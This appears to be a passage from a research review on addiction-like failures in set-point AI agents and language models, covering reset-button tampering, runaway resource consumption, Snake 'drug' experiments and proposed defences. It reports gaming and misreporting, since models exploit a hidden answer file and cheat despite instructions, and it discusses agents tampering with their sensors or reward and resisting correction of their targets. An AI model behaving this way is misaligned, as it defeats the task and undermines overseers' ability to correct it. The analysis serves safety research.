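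The study covers two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO. Metoyer did not change the PPO setting that encourages varied behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents that ended up acting almost at random. The difference between 2 successes and 71 is unlikely to be due to chance, but a different learning algorithm might well avoid the failure.

### Language models with one target and with two

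A language model doesn't need to learn a set point by trial and error, because the user can describe it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would keep to a set point they had been given. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. In each of ten trials, a model had 100 turns to keep a number near its target by choosing how much of a resource to consume, while random changes pushed the number up or down. After every turn, the model received the new value and a reward, which fell if the number was too high or too low.

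Both models mostly succeeded with one number. With two independent numbers, each with a target of 100, both models often let one climb far above its target. They usually managed both numbers well at first, so they seem to have understood the task. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both numbers within about 10 units of their targets for some 40 turns, then began adding to the second number whether or not it needed more. By turn 96, that number was 232 above its target.

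The model went much further in another trial, adding 15 to the second number on turn 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35 on the following turns. By turn 99 its additions had reached 325, and the number stood 10,984 above its target. Yet the model still regulated the first number correctly, keeping it within 10 units of its target on every turn that Pihlakas and Kuriakose list. When the first number dropped 6 below target on turn 99, the model added exactly 6 to it and nothing to the second.

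Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. The model may continue the pattern of its own recent answers instead of following the instructions. It may default to maximising when uncertain, or its training may have taught it to add goals together, so that plenty of one makes up for neglect of another. The network's internal activity might also drift during a long, repetitive task.

The numbers fit the first explanation best. A maximizing model could have taken 325 units on turn 31, but this one went up in steps of 5, as if continuing a number sequence. The same thing happened in a related test without set points, where the model divided 10 units a turn between two goals and each additional unit toward a goal added less benefit than the last. GPT-4o mini chose 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and finally 0 and 10, which it repeated for the rest of the trial, even though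 its instructions included a hint about balance.

Pihlakas and colleagues report that once a model has flipped in this way, it usually doesn't recover. Part of the reason is that the test lets a model correct a shortfall by consuming more but gives it no way to remove an excess, so it can only wait for random changes to bring the number down. This makes an overshoot last longer, but it doesn't explain why the model keeps adding to it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose not to publish totals, so it is hard to say how often the models failed. All their detailed examples of runaway growth with two targets come from GPT-4o mini.

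### Do newer models do better?

Nobody seems to have published the two-target test on the leading models of late 2026. In the nearest recent experiment, *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to control the temperature of a box with a heater and fans. Once a minute for about six hours, a model received the temperatures inside and outside the box and a set point that changed over time. It then chose the heater's power and whether to run the fans.

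The smaller models often misjudged what the heater or the fans would do. The two largest, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, followed the set point accurately. When they could simulate the next ten minutes before acting, they controlled the temperature more smoothly and used less energy.

These runs had about 360 turns, more than three times as many as in BioBlue, so a long task doesn't by itself make a capable model drift. But the box had only one regulated variable, and even the small models in BioBlue mostly succeeded with one variable. GPT-4o is also from 2024, and current agents often complete software projects that would take a person a day or more. They would plausibly pass both tests, but pursuing one clear aim through a long task is not quite the same skill as holding two numbers steady.

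### A drug in the game of Snake

Other researchers have deliberately tried to produce addiction in artificial agents that maximise reward and have no set points. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the video game Snake, in which the player steers a growing snake towards seeds and loses if it hits a wall or its own body. They added a "drug" that gave more reward than a seed but made the snake grow much more. They called behaviour addictive if the agent compulsively pursued short-term reward even though this reduced its total reward over the game.

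On the 64-square grid, a snake that starts with a length of 4 has room to grow by 60. A seed adds 1 to its length and earns 20 points, so a perfect game on seeds alone would earn 1,200. In one version, the drug earned 120 points but added 8 to the snake's length. Each dose earned more than a seed, but the snake would have room for only about seven and a half doses, worth 900 points in all, which is less than it could earn from seeds.

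Agents trained with the drug scored lower than agents on which the drug had no effect. They ate slightly more drug than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may simply have settled into a mediocre strategy. The lower scores are also ambiguous because the drug makes the snake longer and harder to steer, even if the agent eats the drug by accident.

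Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that would guarantee addictive behaviour:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L

where k is how many times more a dose earns than a seed, n² is the number of squares and L is the snake's starting length. They say that their last experiment met it, but with their discount factor of 0.9, k would have had to exceed 55, and they used 6. An agent can still behave this way when the condition doesn't hold, but the experiments did not test the formula.

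A discount factor of 0.9 also means that a reward ten steps away counts for only about a third of its value, so an agent that takes the drug now may be maximising its discounted return. In Redish's model, on which the study draws, the drug makes the agent's estimates more and more wrong, but the Snake drug was only a large, ordinary reward whose true value an agent could learn.

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports a much clearer preference. In a simulated three-dimensional world, strengthening an "addiction" setting raised the share of time agents spent at a drug from zero to between 63 and 78 per cent, while they moved around as much as before. The paper attributes this to the structure of the reward, since the same pattern appeared in a simpler grid world and with a different kind of network. The drug-seeking is therefore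 dependable, but it results from a reward that the experimenters designed.

### Is it addiction or only repetition?

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) also use the word "addictive", to describe much newer language models' repeated use of a hidden solution. They gave models text games and access to a set of files, and hid the solution in one of the files. In one experiment, three models (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each played 20 series of ten games of Wordle, in which the player has to guess a five-letter word. The models remembered earlier games in the same series. A model often played several games before it found the file, but once it had used the file, it almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues take this repetition as a sign of deliberate exploitation.

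The second description is easier to defend than the first. A model that has stored the location of the answer file can win the next game with little effort, so using the file again is efficient if winning is all that counts. Similarly, a student who has found the answer sheet will probably look at it again, and we wouldn't call that an addiction.

Differences between models could also exaggerate the pattern. Suppose one model reads the file in 90 per cent of its games and another never does. The rate across both is 45 per cent, but it is 90 per cent in games where the model has read the file before, because all of those games belong to the first model. The rate would double even if reading the file had no effect on what a model did next.

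Before calling an animal addicted, researchers look for signs beyond repetition, such as escalation, use despite punishment and relapse. Of the agents described here, only GPT-4o mini in BioBlue clearly escalated, and its reward fell as it did so. Metoyer's agents pressed less often as training went on. The typical agent with fast-growing needs spent 71 per cent of its steps on resetting early in training and 27 per cent by the end.

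None of these experiments introduced a punishment after the behaviour had become established. Roth and colleagues found that models sometimes cheated even when their instructions forbade it. But they tested this in separate runs of a single game, so the results don't show whether a model that has already cheated is harder to stop. Pihlakas and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Seungpil Lee and others, in which language models playing slot machines chased their losses and went bankrupt more often when they could choose their own bets. Pihlakas suspects that the models were partly continuing a pattern, as in BioBlue.

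The language models also lacked the lasting change that most theories of addiction require. A trained agent such as Metoyer's stores what it has learned in its network. The models in BioBlue and the Wordle games stored nothing new in their networks during the test, and whatever kept them repeating themselves was in the record of their earlier turns. The repetition would not carry over to a new conversation without that record, whereas escalated cocaine intake in rats can last for months.

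## Would a more capable set-point agent be harder or easier to capture?

A more capable agent would probably have passed Metoyer's test. The best policy was to press the reset button once or twice and still finish the task, and the agents had plenty of chances to learn this. In Metoyer's logs, 79 of the 80 agents with the button in the first task reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 2 per cent of training. Yet 77 of them later failed, and only 7 of those had partly learned the task before losing it. The other 70 seem to have reached the goal by chance and learned nothing from it.

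Capability can also make things worse. Metoyer cites experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited badly specified rewards more, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour. The two findings are compatible, because a better learner gets closer to whatever its reward favours. That helps if the reward favours the intended behaviour and does harm otherwise. Whether a more capable set-point agent is harder or easier to capture therefore depends on who can reach its sensors and targets, and on exactly what its reward measures.

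### How far the animal evidence applies

An animal can rarely tamper with its own sensors. A rat needs an experimenter to implant an electrode, and people needed chemistry to make heroin. A software agent's reading may be a number stored on a computer that the agent can write to. Animal experiments can't tell us how often artificial agents would tamper with their sensors, but they show how a working feedback loop responds to a false reading. When Thrasher lowered the pressure at a dog's only remaining pressure sensor, the dog's real blood pressure rose and stayed high. The same should happen in a machine, because it follows from how feedback works. A more capable machine would hold the wrong level more precisely.

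The set point is easier to locate in a machine than in an animal. Nobody has found a stored target for body fat in the brain, and the target for cocaine seems to rise with use. In most homeostatic learning agents, the designer writes the target into the program. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to keep their energy level near a target that their actions couldn't change. Such an agent might overuse something that satisfied its need, but a growing need wouldn't drive it to escalate as rats do with cocaine. The escalation experiments become relevant if designers let the target adapt, or if training leaves an agent with targets that nobody programmed.

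Yoshida and Man's agents also read their energy level directly from the simulation, whereas an animal has to guess from taste and smell what a meal will do for it. A robot with a good battery gauge is in much the same position as the agents, but most of what people want from an agent has no gauge. It takes time to find out whether a customer is satisfied or a program is correct, and until then the agent has to rely on ratings or quick tests. The overeating research applies well here, since people overate on diets whose early signals were a poor guide to their energy content.

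One of Yoshida and Man's experiments suggests how such an estimate could become a weakness. An agent with food could eat it or pass it to a partner that had none. When the agent's drive depended only on its own energy, it rarely shared, even if it could see its partner's energy level. It did share when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own. In another version, the agent learned to infer its partner's hunger from five numbers that stood in for a facial expression. The same fixed rule produced every agent's expression, so no partner could fake hunger. A partner that could fake it could get food it didn't need.

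People also face stimuli that somebody profits from making hard to resist. An agent that handled money or screened messages would have similar opponents, unlike one alone in a simulation. On the forum LessWrong, a user called faul_sname argued that set-point agents would make better partners than maximisers because others could foresee when they might turn hostile, such as when someone stands between them and water they need. A critic replied that anyone who can predict such an agent can also exploit it, by manipulating the variables it maintains or the signals it reads. faul_sname answered that a maximiser has the same weakness wherever its picture of the world is wrong. That is a fair reply, but it implies that a set point gives no special protection against deception. The danger may be even greater than the biological evidence suggests, since an attacker could try millions of signals on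 a copy of the agent before using one.

A more capable agent may differ most in its foresight. The planner in the 2017 model of cocaine addiction did not predict that a dose would raise its set point, and rats probably can't predict this either. An artificial agent could learn it from the records of other agents. How much that would help depends on how the agent's reward treats a change in the set point.

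### When a moving set point removes the cap

An agent that earns reward by reducing drive can't earn more in total than its starting drive, because it loses reward whenever drive rises again. If the reward function doesn't penalize some of those rises, the cap no longer holds.

An invented example shows the difference. Let drive be D = (h\* − h)², where h\* is the set point and h is the internal level. Suppose h\* starts at 1, h starts at 0, and each dose raises h by 1. The first dose cuts drive from 1 to 0, giving a reward of 1. Then h\* rises to 1.5 and h falls back to 0, raising drive to 2.25. A second dose cuts drive to 0.25, giving a reward of 2. If the agent is also penalized for the increases in drive caused by the rise in h\* (0.25) and the fall in h (2), its total reward is 1 − 0.25 − 2 + 2 = 0.75, which is below the cap of 1. If only reductions in drive count, the total is 3. The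 table continues the example, with h\* rising by 0.5 after each dose.

| Dose | Set point | Drive before | Drive after | Relief | Total if only relief counts | Total if all losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 4 | 10 | −1.25 |

When only relief counts, each dose earns more than the last while the agent's condition gets steadily worse. The general rule, without discounting, is

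total reward = D(0) − D(T) + uncounted rises in drive

where D(0) and D(T) are the drive at the start and the end. The set point doesn't have to move for the cap to fail. If h\* stayed at 1, relief alone would still earn 1 per dose for ever. But a moving set point makes each dose worth more, and it adds a kind of loss that a designer could easily leave out, because drive rises without any change in h.

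Withdrawal is unpleasant, which suggests that animals' reward systems register at least some of these losses. But the losses come late. Suppose an agent knows that it will get only one dose, that its set point will rise one step later, and that the drug will wear off one step after that. With a discount factor γ, the dose is worth

1 − 0.25γ − 2γ²

This is positive when γ is below about 0.65, so an agent that cares about the next step less than about 65 per cent as much as the present one would take a dose that it knows will leave it worse off. A higher γ would change its choice, but better predictions wouldn't.

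### Changing the target or faking the reading

A capable agent might ignore the drug and directly change the quantities that determine its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of doing this. An agent can tamper with its reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into reward, or it can feed that rule false information. If a set-point agent has h at 0 and h\* at 1, lowering h\* to 0 would change the rule, and making the sensor read 1 would falsify the input. Either change would earn a reward of 1 without meeting the need. The paper classes electrodes in rats' brains as tampering with the reward function and virtual-reality headsets as tampering with its input. Metoyer's reset button also changes the input, because it alters the needs that the reward function uses.

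An agent that judges every future outcome by its current target has no reason to lower that target, because by the current target it would still be in need. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of such an agent. One considers that a new target would change its later choices, so it tries to keep the old one. In their example, an agent mistakenly rewarded for collecting rocks avoids the user, who would switch its reward to diamonds. The other version plans as though its target will never change, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

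Neither version is fully protected against something like addiction. An agent that plans as though its target were permanent has no reason to avoid a drug that raises the target as a side effect, so it would take the drug much as the simulated rats did. An agent that guards its target would have some reason to refuse the drug, because it would foresee itself holding h at 1.5, which gives a drive of 0.25 measured against its present target. But it would ignore the extra distress of withdrawal, because without the drug h would be 0, and by its present target that is no worse than where it began. It would also resist its owners if they had set the target wrongly and wanted to fix it.

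Everitt and colleagues suggest preventing input tampering by basing reward on what the agent believes instead of what its sensor shows. They imagine an agent that sticks pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. The camera shows diamonds, but the agent knows they are pictures, so a reward based on its beliefs doesn't increase. People don't seem to have this protection, since someone who knows that saccharin contains no sugar still finds it sweet. A more capable agent should have more accurate beliefs, so this defence could improve with capability. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must at least sometimes reveal the truth.

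These results show what an agent has reason to do if, among other assumptions, its reward function affects the world only through its actions. A particular learner may act differently. For example, Metoyer's agents failed at their task even though they had no reason to abandon it.

### Can an agent with a limited goal stop making sure?

The cap limits what an agent can gain, but not how hard it will work to avoid a loss. An agent at its set point can only try to stay there. The agent with 100 paperclips is in this position, and it can always recount them to be more certain of the total. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such an agent might redirect most of the world's resources to making sure it has 100.

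For the 100 paperclips, the expected loss from a possible shortage was 1. If each safety measure cuts the remaining risk to a tenth, the first is worth 0.9, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. An agent that needs 0.05 in effort for each measure will take two and stop. A more capable agent that needs only 0.0005 will take four. The number of measures grows slowly as the effort falls, but the agent counts only its own effort, so if its fourth measure is to take over a power station, it ignores the harm to everyone else.

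The LessWrong critic concluded that an agent that tries to reduce its chance of future imbalance is a maximiser in "a paper-thin disguise", and that one that doesn't try won't be very capable. faul_sname proposed an agent that acts when it predicts that a variable will leave its acceptable range and stops once the predicted value is back inside. Such an agent could plan far ahead and still have a stopping rule, so the critic's two options don't cover every case. The critic also argued that crude selection pressures would not produce a capable agent with such modest aims. This argument is harder to answer because it depends on what training rewards.

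A tolerance band can supply the stopping rule, but it has to apply to the agent's uncertainty as well as to the variable. If any number of paperclips from 95 to 105 is acceptable, the agent can still be unsure whether it has miscounted and there are really 90. If it needs to be only 99 per cent sure that the number is in range, it can stop there. But an extreme plan that makes it 99.99 per cent sure would also qualify, because the band doesn't restrict how the agent reaches the threshold.

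*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) offers a more complete design. The user gives the agent a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration, and the agent never tries to maximise any of the quantities involved. The aspiration might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. At every step, the agent works out which average results are still achievable and chooses its actions, partly at random, so that the expected result stays within the set. If it wants an expected total of 5, and a cautious action leads to 2 while a bold one leads to 10, it can take the bold action with probability 3/8.

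Many policies usually satisfy an aspiration, so the agent can prefer safe ones. It might do the task much as people normally do, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could make its surroundings very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these safety measures too. They suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is a precaution, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

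Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet any achievable aspiration, on average, if its model of the world is correct. But a heating system that kept a room at 0 °C half the time and 40 °C the other half would average 20 °C, so they suggest favouring actions that reduce the variation. The proof also requires a finite world in which no situation ever recurs. A set-point agent keeps returning to the same state, so for the proof to apply, its designers would have to treat each moment as a separate state. The reported numerical tests used small random decision trees to see how much computation one part of the method needs, so they don't show how a capable trained agent would behave.

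### Protecting sensors and charging for self-adjustment

The most direct defence is to put the sensor where the agent can't reach it. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers. Duplicate sensors protect against a single fault. If three thermometers read 20, 20 and 27 °C, their average is 22.3 °C, but their median is still 20 °C. However, the system may then ignore a real change that only one sensor detects, such as a fire in one corner of the room. Sensors of the same kind also tend to fail together, so it is safer to use different kinds. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet, but the body can later detect that it supplied no energy. The sensors must also be separate, unlike in Metoyer's agents, where one press reset all three needs.

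Penalizing self-adjustment has the best experimental support. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for all of Metoyer's agents to learn their task, and it shortened the typical episode near the end of training from 635 steps to 35. But the penalty needed depends on how much the agent gains by tampering. When needs grew faster, the penalty had to be about three times as large before the best policy in the simplified grid stopped tampering. Designers may not know how much a more complex agent would gain, and an agent that can rewrite its reward function could remove the penalty.

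The timing of a penalty matters more when the set point moves. In the invented example with only relief counted, a penalty of 2.5 per dose deters an agent that has never taken the drug, because its first dose gains it only 1. An agent that has already taken four doses gains 5 from the next and will take it anyway. The shock experiments with rats point the same way, since the rats with long access to cocaine soon returned to their old rate of use and the others did not. But a penalty from the start may also make the agent put off adjustments it needs, such as recalibrating a worn sensor.

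### Adding needs and limiting drift

Giving an agent several needs might stop any one of them from dominating. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that having an optimal zone for each objective lowers the stakes and reduces the incentive for extreme behaviour. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes giving agents internal variables such as energy, heat and strain, each with a preferred range, so that success at a task may not make up for severe internal instability. The best evidence for this approach comes from animal studies, in which most rats chose a sweet drink over cocaine and company over drugs.

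The evidence from artificial agents is less encouraging. Both GPT-4o mini and many of Metoyer's agents regulated one variable and neglected others. Metoyer's design capped each need at 1, so neglecting one could add at most 1 to drive. A designer could instead let the penalty keep growing, so that a neglected need would eventually outweigh any fixed attraction. But every extra need adds a sensor to protect and a variable that someone could manipulate.

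Limiting how far a set point can move is the obvious response to escalation, though nobody seems to have tested this remedy in a learning agent. A loose limit does little. The 2017 cocaine model let the set point no more than double, and its agents still became addicted. In the invented example, a limit of 1.5 would cap the reward for each dose at 2, but if only relief counted, the agent could still collect 2 per dose indefinitely. To prevent that, the reward would have to count losses as well as relief.

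A tight limit on changes to the target would also block useful ones. Raising the body's temperature target in a fever helps fight infection, and an animal that could not reset its blood pressure reflex would struggle to run. A robot with a fixed target might cope badly in a new climate. One compromise is to let the target move quickly but return by default, as the blood pressure reflex does after a short stress. Another is to let only people change it, which requires an agent that doesn't resist correction.

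### Opponent processes as a brake

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using an opponent process to prevent excess. The method, HALO, gives each repeatable behaviour an a-process, which counts in its favour, and a slower b-process, which counts against it. Because the b-processes add up when the behaviour is repeated often, the agent can calculate the best rate and an upper limit. For an unfamiliar behaviour, the agent would start from the values for similar behaviours or ask a person.

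Henry and colleagues demonstrated HALO with a simulated office of ten people who needed about one paperclip an hour. The benefit peaked at 0.015 paperclips a minute and fell to zero at about 0.025, or one and a half an hour. When the office needed a single batch of five, the limit was about 12 paperclips. But they had adjusted the strength of the b-process by hand to put the peak where they wanted it. The simulation shows that this kind of curve can represent a sensible limit, but no agent learned the limit or had a chance to get around it. Some settings produce a curve with no limit, which would leave a paperclip maximiser unrestrained.

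In the moving-baseline theory of addiction, however, the b-process gives the user a reason to take another dose. Whether it discourages the behaviour therefore depends on how the agent chooses. An agent that adds up all the effects of a behaviour over time will do it less, while one that seeks only immediate relief may do it more. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that understood the mechanism might turn to short-term gains, and say that designers would have to build in a priority for long-term welfare.

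The brake also responds to repetition rather than harm. It could slow an agent that had good reason to repeat an action many times, such as pumping water out of a flooded building, unless someone had adjusted the limit for emergencies. To prevent an action that is disastrous the first time, someone would have to set its limit to zero in advance.
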